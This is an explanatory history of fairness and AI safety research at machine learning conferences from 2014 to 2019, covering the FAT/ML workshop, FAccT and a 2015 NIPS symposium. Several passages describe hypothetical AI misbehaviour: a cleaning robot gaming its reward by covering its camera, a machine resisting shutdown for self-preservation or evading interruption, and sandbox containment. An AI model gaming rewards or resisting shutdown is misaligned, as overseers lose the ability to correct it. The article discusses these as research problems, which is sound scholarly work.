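# Fairness and Safety Research at the Machine Learning Conferences, 2014–2019

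## The conferences, the two communities and what counts as mixing

Between 2014 and 2019, two groups of researchers concerned about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) brought their work to the same machine learning conferences. Fairness researchers studied discrimination, accountability and transparency in automated decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and bail. AI safety researchers studied how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, including future systems far more capable than those of the time. Their main meeting place was the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until November 2018 and NeurIPS since. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was the field's other large general conference.

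At the conferences, the two groups shared some programmes, a few methods and several disputes. It is harder to tell whether they also worked together, because two groups can spend a week at a conference of thousands without learning much about each other.

### How the conferences work

In most sciences, researchers publish in journals and go to conferences to talk. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes peer-reviewed conferences as computing's primary publication venue, with a standing equal to or above that of journals. A paper in the proceedings of NIPS or ICML therefore counts towards a job or a promotion much as a journal article does for a biologist.

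These papers make up the main programme. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes how the conference chose them in 2016. Authors submitted 2,425 papers. Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Most papers went to six reviewers, who gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Authors could respond in a written rebuttal, and pairs of area chairs (researchers who each oversaw a batch of submissions) then accepted 568 papers, or about 23%.

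The scoring guide also defined a 3 as poster level (roughly the top 30% of submissions), a 4 as oral level (the top 3%) and a 5 as award level (about one paper in a thousand). At a poster session, the author stands beside a printed sheet and explains the work to whoever stops. An oral is a talk from the stage, and only 45 papers were given one in 2016. The following year's opening slides, NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017* (2017), show that 679 of 3,240 submissions were accepted, 40 as orals, 112 as "spotlights" (shorter talks) and 527 as posters only. Shah and colleagues point to a controlled experiment at NIPS 2014 that found high disagreement among reviewers, so a single rejection is weak evidence about a paper's quality.

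NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2017) gave "Fairness Accountability and Transparency" its own entry in the main programme's list of applications. It had no entry for safety, so safety researchers had to submit under another heading, such as reinforcement learning.

The rest of the week includes invited talks and tutorials. The organisers choose the speakers for the invited talks, of which there were seven in 2017. An invitation brings prestige and a large audience, but the talk is not peer reviewed. Tutorials are teaching sessions chosen from proposals. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Call for Tutorials* (2017) offered nine places of about two hours each, three at a time, for subjects that were reasonably mature and of interest to a substantial part of the community. Acceptance is therefore a sign that the chairs consider a subject worth teaching to people outside it.

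Symposia and workshops came at the end of the week. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops* (2017), a symposium covered one broad theme for the main conference audience, from 3 p.m. into the evening. The chairs were especially keen that year on themes about machine learning's impact on society. Workshops filled the next two days, meeting for seven hours a day, and each covered a narrower subject for a medium-sized audience. The call encouraged controversial issues and open problems. It offered no travel money for speakers, so some organisers raised their own.

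Workshop organisers have a lot of freedom. The call for workshops from ICML (2017) gave them control over format, style and content, "largely autonomous from the main conference". Workshop papers tend to be short (the NIPS Workshop on Bayesian Optimization's *Call for papers* (2017) set a maximum of four pages) and usually do not count as formal publications, so authors can submit a fuller version to a conference later. Workshops are the easiest way for a new subject to get onto the programme, but they also carry the least standing.

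Conference attendance grew quickly in these years. Official counts from NeurIPS (2025) show attendance rising from 2,581 in 2014 to 3,852 in 2015, 5,231 in 2016, 8,008 in 2017, 8,648 in 2018 and 13,000 in 2019. Accounts from the time differ, especially for 2016. The safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, wrote of almost 6,000 people that year, while Shah and colleagues gave 8,000. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) puts ICML's 2019 attendance at about 6,400. Most attendees were not presenting papers. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, compared the roughly 400 accepted papers with the attendance and concluded that most people had come to learn and socialise.

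Fairness and safety together were a small part of what drew conference attendees. The AI Index report includes a search, mostly of titles, for ethics-related words in 110,108 papers from leading AI, machine learning and robotics venues. Papers with such words were a small fraction of the total, though their number was rising fast. The search would probably miss a safety paper with a purely technical title, but the order of magnitude is unlikely to be wrong.

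### The fairness community

Around 2014 to 2016, fairness researchers studied programs that learn from past records and then make decisions about people, or advise those who do. They asked whether such a program treats one group worse than another, whether anyone can see how it reached its result, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Many of these researchers knew each other through FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency that began at NIPS 2014.

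A typical problem was the biased risk score. A court wants to know how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A developer takes the records of past defendants, marks those the police arrested again, and trains a model to predict rearrest for new defendants. But the records measure arrests, and police arrest people at different rates in different places for the same conduct. A model that fits the records well will pick up that difference. Removing race from the inputs does not solve this, because a home address or a count of earlier arrests carries much of the same information.

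Suppose two groups each include 1,000 people who would not reoffend, and the model rates 400 of these people as high-risk in the first group and 200 in the second. Those in the first group are then twice as likely to face a harsher sentence because of a crime they were never going to commit. The model's overall accuracy will not reveal this disparity.

In a 2016 newspaper article, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, cited racial bias in such scores as part of her argument. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces her example to an investigation by the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues. The AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies the social implications of AI, republished a news report with two examples from outside the courts: Google's photo service, which in 2015 labelled some black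 people as gorillas, and image-processing software that learned gender stereotypes from its data and amplified them.

Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists all took part in this work. Technology companies funded some of it by paying researchers' salaries. Microsoft, for example, employed both Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork.

### The safety community

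Safety researchers started from a different worry, that a system might competently pursue the wrong objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented the subject in a form that machine learning researchers could work on. It discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system.

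Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot as their running example. The robot learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to choose actions that raise the total. Suppose the designer grants reward whenever the robot sees no mess. The robot can earn that reward by cleaning the office, but also by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque, either of which may take less effort. This is reward hacking, in which the robot finds an easy solution that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. More training does not help, because, as they point out, a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data.

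The same paper lists four other problems. A robot may knock over a vase because nobody included vases in the objective (negative side effects). It may need human judgement more often than people can supply it (scalable oversight). It may do damage while experimenting, for example by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). It may also use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

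One part of the community came from philosophy, and its best-known text was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on machines that far exceed human intelligence. Baum observes that concern about the distant future attracted unusually many philosophers and cosmologists. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, distanced themselves somewhat from that tradition. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which risked making the discussion speculative and imprecise.

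Donors interested in the long run funded part of the field. Krakovna reported from NIPS 2015 that OpenAI, a non-profit announced during the conference, had $1 billion in pledges. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) names the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, among the groups that explicitly prioritized risks from advanced AI. Crawford complained in her article that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and she called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

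### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The two subjects were usually called "near-term" and "long-term". Near-term issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, concerned systems already in use, while long-term issues concerned much more advanced AI. Baum called the advocates of each "presentists" and "futurists", but acknowledged that this was a generalisation and that some experts thought both subjects deserved attention.

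Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that authors often defined "near-term" and "long-term" by different criteria. Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone counted four separate dimensions behind the terms: how capable the systems are, how far ahead the impacts lie, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. A biased risk score involves simple technology and a well-documented harm, but that harm could still be lasting or large.

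Fairness researchers had reason to object to the label "near-term", because it implied that their work mattered less. Baum writes that people who hold the ethical outlook behind much long-term work regard the "merely near-term" as trivial by comparison, and he suggests that present cases of racial bias may have little effect on humanity's distant future. He also notes the irony that both positions are driven by the same principle of equality, applied in one case to defendants of different races and in the other to people alive now and people not yet born.

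Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge and were not fairness researchers, offered a reply by asking whether injustices from current systems might have lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality. A longer prison sentence, for example, can leave a person without a job and a family without an income, and heavier policing of the same district can produce the arrest records from which the next model learns. How long such effects persist is an empirical question. Baum states his side only as a possibility, and Prunkl and Whittlestone pose theirs as a question for research.

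Safety researchers could also apply the label to other people's work. In her report on NIPS 2016, Krakovna listed a symposium on machine learning and the law and a workshop on interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people) under "near-term AI safety issues". She meant this as a welcome, but a lawyer at the symposium might not have thought of the topic as part of AI safety.

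The idea of two camps also encouraged people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an exchange in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by using a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem already.

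The depth of the division is disputed. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a 2019 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes "two seemingly separate communities" and calls the perceived disconnection a mistake, since policies and collaborations formed around present issues could shape long-term outcomes. Most of these descriptions come from authors who wanted to reconcile the two sides and so had a reason to look for a gap. Their accounts alone do not establish how wide it was at the conferences.

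### Four levels of mixing

What people did is a better test of mixing. The two communities could come into contact at four levels, by sharing a programme, people, papers or methods. The examples that follow are invented.

The fairness and safety communities can mix at four levels, which are the programme, people, papers and methods. They mix in the programme when a conference schedules a workshop on biased hiring software and a workshop on safe robots for the same Friday. They mix through people when a researcher known for her work on credit scoring joins the robot workshop's committee, reads its submissions and helps choose its speakers. They mix in papers when she and a specialist in reward design write about a welfare agency whose software saves money by rejecting valid claims, and authors from both communities cite the result. They mix in methods when a fairness researcher adapts a program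 built by a safety researcher. The original program searches for the smallest change in a scene that makes a robot fail, and the adapted version searches for the smallest change in a loan application, perhaps only the surname, that reverses the decision.

Appearing on the same conference programme is little evidence that two communities mixed. Organisers submit workshop proposals separately, the chairs accept many of them, and the organisers of different workshops need not speak to each other. The workshops then run at the same time. On 9 December 2016, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016), the interpretability workshop met in a hotel while the deep reinforcement learning workshop met in one of the conference's numbered areas, so anyone interested in both had to choose one or move between them. By 2018 the programme had grown to 42 workshops, as VentureBeat's *8 takeaways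 from NeurIPS 2018* (2018) reported, enough for almost any two subjects to appear together. The 2017 call for papers invited work on both music modelling and brain imaging, but that does not suggest that the two groups collaborate.

The other levels give stronger evidence, but they need checking too. An organiser may invite one speaker from the other community for balance and never write to that person again. A citation may be a courtesy. Amodei and colleagues, for example, cite work on fairness in their first paragraph, say that they strongly support it, and go on to a different class of problem. Two groups may share a method because each took it from statistics, and they can use it for years without reading one another. To distinguish borrowing from coincidence, one has to check whom the later authors cite for the method and what they say they took from it.

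## The fairness workshop, from NIPS 2014 to ICML 2018

The FAT/ML workshop ran five times between December 2014 and July 2018, and only the first edition was at NIPS. By the fifth, several of its organisers had also founded a conference, which still meets every year.

### Montreal, 2014

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at IBM, and Solon Barocas, then at Princeton, organised the first workshop. Early in 2014, President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data". The officials who wrote the resulting report warned that decisions based on such data could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and asked for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as a response to that request in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014).

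The two organisers asked how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it") could be accurate without discriminating, and which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful. They wanted classifiers that people could interpret, and practical ways to test existing ones against a policy. They also asked whether a classifier stays accurate once the public can see what it relies on. If a lender reveals that it favours applicants with three credit cards, people will get a third card, and the number of cards will no longer predict much.

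The workshop met in Montreal on Friday 12 December. A data scientist who sat on the closing panel described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She had left a job in 2011 to study these questions and believed nobody else was working on them at the time. At the workshop she found lawyers, computer scientists and policy people.

Michael Tschantz presented work with Anupam Datta on Google's advertising. They used browsers with no history to simulate users, and compared the advertisements shown to "men" and "women" who were otherwise identical. The "men" saw far more advertisements for career coaching connected with jobs paying over $200,000. The advertiser may have chosen to target men, so the experiment could not show whether Google was to blame. The blogger also wondered how long such a finding stays true, since Google constantly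 updates its algorithm.

Sorelle Friedler spoke about work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian that became one of the field's standard references. Home addresses can stand in for race, so they proposed testing whether someone can still predict a person's group from the remaining data. If so, a model trained on those data can still discriminate. To repair the data, they ranked people within their own group and gave the model only the rank. The model then receives the same value for a woman who scores higher than 70% of women as for a man who scores higher than 70% of men. The blogger pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action, which she thought was an argument for affirmative action.

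Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that an agency could use to prove it had applied the same procedure to everyone. The records would expose a court that applied different rules to different defendants, but not one that applied an unfair rule consistently.

The blogger missed the first two talks because of cancelled flights. None of the talks she described dealt with AI safety, and Hardt and Barocas had not mentioned it in their announcement. According to the workshop book from NIPS (2014), another workshop on the same floor at the same hours, "From Bad Models to Good Policies", discussed how a system can choose acceptable actions when its model of the world is wrong. Its organisers did list "robustness, safety, and risk-aversion" among the relevant approaches, with applications such as robotics and air-traffic control.

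### Lille, 2015

The second workshop, held at ICML in Lille on 11 July 2015, had seven organisers (ICML, 2015). Hardt and Barocas had brought in Friedler, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian, Kroll and Hanna Wallach, a computer scientist who had argued in Montreal for pairing machine learning specialists with social scientists. All five had spoken at the first workshop or co-written work presented there.

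Nick Diakopoulos opened the day with a talk on algorithmic accountability in journalism, according to ICML's schedule. Three talks on discrimination in data mining followed, then four contributed papers. One paper, by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, proposed a way to build fairness into the training of a classifier that draws a boundary through the data and accepts the people on one side of it. Let *z* be a person's group, coded as 0 or 1, and let *d* be the person's distance from the boundary, positive if the classifier accepts them and negative if it rejects them. Zafar and colleagues trained the classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping the average of (*z* − mean of *z*) × *d* close to zero.

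That average is the covariance between group and distance. If members of one group tend to be deeper in the accepted region, the covariance moves away from zero and the training procedure has to shift the boundary. A designer can trade some accuracy for fairness by setting how far from zero the covariance may go. The classifier needs group labels only during training, which matters where the law forbids using them in the decision. The covariance is only a proxy for the difference in acceptance rates, so keeping it small does not guarantee that the rates are equal.

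No talk on the schedule concerned safety. Jürgen Schmidhuber was due to speak on "Recursive Self-Improvement" in the workshop on automatic machine learning at 2 p.m., the same time as the paper by Zafar and colleagues. Self-improving machines were a central worry for the part of the safety community that had grown out of philosophy. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who studied idealised, fully general learning agents, also spoke in the reinforcement learning workshop at ICML that week.

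### New York, 2016

The third edition was held outside the machine learning conferences. According to the workshop's 2016 call for papers, it met in New York on 18 November alongside the Data Transparency Lab, a conference on how companies use personal data. The programme had grown from four contributed papers to at least 23 talks and posters. Carmelyn Malalis, the head of New York City's human rights commission, spoke about enforcing the law in an era of algorithms. Kate Crawford, who had that year dismissed worries about superintelligence as a distraction, joined the closing panel on building a community.

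Two posters probably shaped later research more than anything else at the workshop. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, both proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

The imaginary risk score in the earlier example wrongly labels as high-risk 400 of the 1,000 people in one group who would not reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. Suppose that another 1,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second do reoffend, and that the score correctly labels 60% of them in each group as high-risk.

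| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 1,000 | 500 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 600 | 300 |
| Would not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 20% |

The company selling this score can truthfully claim that a high-risk label means the same thing in both groups. A defendant in the first group can reply, just as truthfully, that a person who would never reoffend is twice as likely to get the label there. Chouldechova showed that this follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then:

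false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

When *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false-positive rates must differ. A better algorithm can narrow the gap but cannot close it unless every high-risk label is correct. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved a similar result for scores with many levels, with exceptions only for perfect prediction and for groups that reoffend at equal rates.

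The result explained a public dispute about the court scores that Julia Angwin and her colleagues had investigated. Angwin's team had compared false-positive rates, while the company behind the scores had defended them by pointing out that a given score was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both sides could be right about the numbers, but a court or a legislature still has to choose between kinds of error.

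One talk in New York came close to a safety topic. Sarah Bird, Barocas, Crawford, Wallach and Fernando Diaz discussed the ethics of systems that experiment on their own, for example by trying different treatments on users to learn which works best. Amodei and colleagues had written about a similar problem, safe exploration, five months earlier. In both cases, the system learns by trying things, and somebody else bears the consequences of a bad trial. But both groups could have taken the problem from the much older literature on trial-and-error learning.

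### The last two editions

The fourth edition, in 2017, probably met with KDD, the main data mining conference, in Halifax that August. SoGood's *Related events*, a list kept by another workshop, includes the fairness workshop but not its host. KDD's programme that year had a keynote by Cynthia Dwork called "What's Fair?", according to dblp's *23rd KDD 2017* (2017), an index of the proceedings. If the workshop was in Halifax, 2017 was its second consecutive year away from both NIPS and ICML, just as safety researchers were starting to hold workshops at those conferences.

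The workshop returned to ICML for its fifth edition, in Stockholm on 14 and 15 July 2018. In the call for papers, the organisers (FAT/ML, 2018) put special emphasis on biased data and on causal inference, the study of what would change if someone intervened. They asked how different fairness criteria trade off against each other, a question the New York posters had made hard to avoid, and whether turning fairness into a computational problem was itself dangerous.

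Safety researchers could have answered some of the questions in that call. The organisers asked what evidence would convince an outsider that a model works as intended, how to manage the risks of autonomous experimentation, and whether adversarial conditions could expose the workings of an inscrutable algorithm. But their examples were loans and predictions of reoffending, and they did not mention safety, value alignment or advanced AI.

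### Why the organisers founded a conference

Like other workshops, FAT/ML gave its authors an audience of machine learning researchers but no proceedings. In 2018 it still accepted only four-page papers and posted them on its website, which did little for their authors' careers. Wallach's 2014 talk also appeared as an essay on Medium, where it reached readers who had not been in Montreal. Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* describes the essay as a near transcript.

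Lawyers and social scientists had even less to gain, because they publish in journals and had no other reason to attend a machine learning conference. The subject was also being split among separate workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. The new conference, FAT*, was meant to cover them all (the asterisk is a programmer's wildcard, standing for whatever might follow). Its aim, according to its press release (FAT*, 2018), was to bring the technical community together with scholars from law, public policy and the social sciences.

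The call for papers from FAT* (2017) addressed the publishing problem. Submissions were to be eight to ten pages long, and accepted papers would appear in published proceedings. Authors who needed to keep a paper eligible for a law review could publish only an abstract, and reviewers would not know which option they had chosen. The organisers also welcomed longer versions of workshop papers, so authors could expand a four-page FAT/ML paper and submit it.

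FAT* first met at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018, three weeks after the first AIES conference and less than three months after Barocas and Hardt taught a tutorial on fairness at NIPS. Barocas was general chair, and Friedler chaired the programme committee with Christo Wilson. Five of the track chairs listed by FAccT, as the conference is now called, had already presented or co-written work at the FAT/ML workshop: Datta, Chouldechova, Aaron Roth, Michael Kearns and Aws Albarghouthi.

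The first conference accepted 17 peer-reviewed papers, 25% of those submitted, so there must have been about 70 submissions. It sold out with 450 attendees, according to the following year's call for papers (Ekstrand 2018, *CFP*). One of the two keynote speakers, Deborah Hellman, was a law professor. PMLR published the proceedings, which include a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that became one of the best known in the field. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

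The FAT* call for papers listed topics under fairness, accountability and transparency but had no entry for safety, so a safety researcher would have had to submit under a heading such as interpretability or audits. The founders had set out to bridge disciplines, specifically law and the social sciences.

### From FAT* to FAccT

The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, for its second meeting, in Atlanta in 2019. According to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), it took the name FAccT just after the 2020 meeting in Barcelona. The 2020 organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, along with sessions for criticism of the field, an idea they took from a workshop at NeurIPS 2018.

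Some of that criticism was about the emphasis on mathematics. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, an attendee at the first conference had already remarked on a "mathematization of ethics" in the papers. _Four Years of FAccT_ (2022) cites repeated complaints from inside the community that researchers spent too much effort on formulas for fair outcomes and too little on problems such as AI governance.

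FAccT has since grown quickly. The 2025 meeting in Athens received 812 submissions, up from 725 in 2024, and accepted 218 (FAccT, 2025). The June 2026 meeting in Montreal, where the workshop had started, received 985, about fourteen times as many as in 2018, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026). The largest group of those accepted papers, 115, dealt with evaluating systems, and 30 dealt with law and policy.

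FAccT now includes safety in its scope. Its 2026 call for papers lists "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" (those that study a system together with the people and institutions around it), value alignment, and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). None of these was in the call for the first conference. It is less clear how much safety work is accepted, because the chairs count accepted papers under six broad headings, none of which is safety.

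The same call rules out work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing and work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". A study of whose opinions shape a chatbot trained on human ratings would presumably qualify, but a proof about the incentives of an imagined superintelligent machine probably would not. Part of the safety community began with arguments of that second kind.

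## Symposia on the social impact of machine learning, 2015–2016

The fairness workshop moved to ICML in 2015, so NIPS had none that year. On 10 December, NIPS attendees in Montreal could go to a six-hour symposium called "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning". Cynthia Dwork, a founder of fairness theory, was on a panel there with Nick Bostrom and with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

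### How the symposium came about

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Elon Musk, who had invested in the company and read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, admitted in *AI and ML Futures 4* (2016) that the machine learning community's reaction, including his own, varied "between incredulity and ridicule". At the banquet after NIPS 2014, he and several colleagues discussed how the publicity might affect their research. Their priorities differed (his were data and privacy), but they agreed that they should join the debate, because otherwise others would conduct it for them.

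The committee planning NIPS 2015 revived an old format, the symposium, to give large subjects such as deep learning long sessions of their own and keep them from dominating the conference. It chose three proposals, including one from Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan. Osborne, at Oxford, studied which jobs computers might take over. Weller, at Cambridge, worked on probabilistic models. Shanahan, at Imperial College London, worked on cognitive robotics and had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina*.

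The organisers had help from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Musk gave $10 million for safety research through FLI in 2015. Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015* that FLI was co-sponsoring the event and that its grant recipients would be among those invited to submit posters. In *Algorithms Among Us*, a page kept by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the organisers thanked Richard Mallah of FLI for helping to set up the symposium, and Krakovna and Conn for further help. None of the fairness workshop's organisers was on the committee or any of the panels.

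The symposium's organisers, Osborne, Weller and Shanahan, started from public alarm about AI and wanted to draw attention to privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They also warned that researchers who stayed out of public debate could be harmed by it, as they thought had happened in genetic engineering. Their list did not include discrimination, which had been the focus of Hardt and Barocas's workshop in the same city a year earlier. Hardt and Barocas had started from a government report on the subject.

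They divided the programme into three sessions, with dinner before the last.

| Session | Time | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term issues | 3:00–4:30 p.m. | Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Dietterich, Finale Doshi-Velez, Cynthia Dwork, Ian Kerr, Neil Lawrence |
| Human-level AI | 5:00–6:00 p.m. | Tom Dietterich, Yann LeCun, Shane Legg, Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng |
| Research priorities | 7:00–9:00 p.m. | Nick Bostrom, Tom Dietterich, Cynthia Dwork, Yann LeCun, Shane Legg, Percy Liang, Richard Mallah, Andrew Ng |

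### The near-term session

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about jobs after an overview from Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. He argued that the machines of the industrial revolution had replaced physical power, while computers were starting to supply mental power and might replace people instead of helping them. An attendee described Brynjolfsson's graphs of American incomes as "horrifying and enraging" in *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015).

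Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, spoke about liability. A manufacturer is usually responsible for a defective product, but a self-driving car that hits a wall to save a child may be doing what its makers intended. Kerr mentioned *volenti non fit injuria*, the legal principle that people who knowingly accept a risk cannot claim for the resulting harm. A court might apply it to the car's passenger. He also asked who is to blame when someone ignores advice from a program with an uneven record and the advice turns out to be right.

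The six-member panel that followed lasted 40 minutes. Its members were asked how to make AI as beneficial as possible in the near term, with economic, legal and data issues as suggested subjects. The attendee's notes include the point that automation has been taking people's jobs for a long time, but that this does not necessarily make it acceptable. They also mention the dangers of both too much and too little regulation, and how readily people forgive human mistakes in medicine.

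One exchange was close to the safety community's main concern. A panellist (the attendee was reasonably confident that it was Lawrence) said that sometimes, especially in ethics, there is no right answer because nobody knows what the objective should be, and that trying to encode a single system of values might be futile. Another panellist replied that researchers already had robust loss functions, which let them optimise an objective that might be misspecified. A loss function gives each error a penalty, and training reduces the total. A robust one might, for example, cap the penalty for any single error, so that a few bad records cannot distort the whole model.

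That reply works if the objective is roughly right and the data contain some mistakes. It doesn't help much if people disagree about what counts as a mistake, because capping the penalties can't resolve that disagreement. For example, a lender may regard an unpaid loan as the worst outcome, while an applicant who would have repaid cares more about being refused.

None of the points in the attendee's notes concerned discrimination, although one of the panellists had helped to define it mathematically. In 2011 Dwork and four colleagues, including Moritz Hardt, had proposed a rule now called individual fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) summarises it as treating similar individuals similarly, and contrasts it with statistical parity, which compares only whole groups. For a yes-or-no decision the rule is:

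|*P*(yes for *x*) − *P*(yes for *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are any two people, *P* is the probability that the system approves a person, and *d* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two differ in ways relevant to the decision. If *d* is 0.05 and one applicant has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 55% and 65%. Choosing *d* is the hard part, because someone has to decide which differences between people are relevant. Dwork's theory therefore depends on a judgement about values much like the one the panel was arguing over. She had given a newspaper interview about discriminatory algorithms four months before the symposium.

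### The panel on human-level AI

LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, began by saying he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant. He and Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, thought human-level systems were too distant to spend time on. Both also raised the possibility of another "AI winter", a long period in which progress stalls.

Ng was already known for comparing worries about general AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium, according to Krakovna, he compared them to worries about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. In *NIPS 2015 by the day*, he compares working on general AI to colonising Alpha Centauri, and in *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), the comparison is with the difficulties of travelling there. All three versions make the problem sound too remote to be worth preparing for.

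Ng's main argument was that even the best forecasters could not predict anything five years ahead, so predictions about a more distant future were useless. Shanahan, the moderator, replied that anyone completely uncertain about what happens after five years cannot rule out general AI in twenty. Saying "not for decades" is itself a long-range forecast, so Ng could not rely on it if such forecasts were useless. The reply doesn't show that general AI is likely within twenty years, or that researchers in 2015 could do anything useful about it.

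LeCun compared the remaining obstacles to mountains in fog, with a few visible and an unknown number behind them. He also thought people imagined advanced AI as too human. In his view, evolution had given people survival instincts, and machines would lack the drives that make people harm each other. He saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into them.

Bostrom had already answered a version of this argument in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Self-preservation could therefore appear without anybody building it in. The disagreement depends on how far ahead a future system would plan and what it would know about its own situation, which neither LeCun nor Bostrom could settle by pointing to the systems of 2015.

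Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said that preparation should cover "better AI", not only general AI, because security and risk problems had already appeared. Another panellist expected general AI to arrive gradually as researchers added capabilities, with no single event to prepare for. Both remarks weakened the division between near-term and long-term problems. But the panel had been asked if, how and when human-level AI would arrive, so it had little reason to discuss systems already in use.

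Unemployment came up across the sessions. Ng called it the biggest challenge. LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine, but Brynjolfsson and Ng thought technology was now changing too fast for the comparison. Bostrom said the arrival of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than the industrial revolution. He was still fairly optimistic about life without work, since aristocrats, children and retired people had enjoyed it. According to Conn, almost everyone on the stage agreed that AI could seriously harm the job market.

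### Research priorities and the dispute over interpretability

After dinner, Bostrom spoke, followed by Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who later co-wrote a fairness paper. Liang's talk was titled "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". A specification is an exact statement of what a program should do. The specification for a program that sorts numbers is simple (return the same numbers, smallest first), and anyone can check the result against it, but nobody can write one that exact for a program that gives advice or cares for a patient.

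The final panel took up a conditional question. If human-level AI will eventually succeed, what research should start now to make a good outcome more likely? Legg said that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". The danger was not imminent in the way the media suggested, but the research problems deserved more thought and money. He recommended work on four of them:

- Goal-system stability is the problem of ensuring that a system keeps its intended goals as it learns or changes itself.
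- Interruptibility means that people can stop a system without it learning to prevent them. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it might learn to stay out of reach.
- Sandboxing, or containment, means running a system where it cannot affect the outside world while people test it.
- Legg also wanted researchers to formalise thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*, turning stories about dangerous machines into problems that they could state and analyse precisely.

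This list was a better answer to Ng than an argument about dates because it named work that could start immediately. Ng told the symposium that safety research was not for him but that someone should do it.

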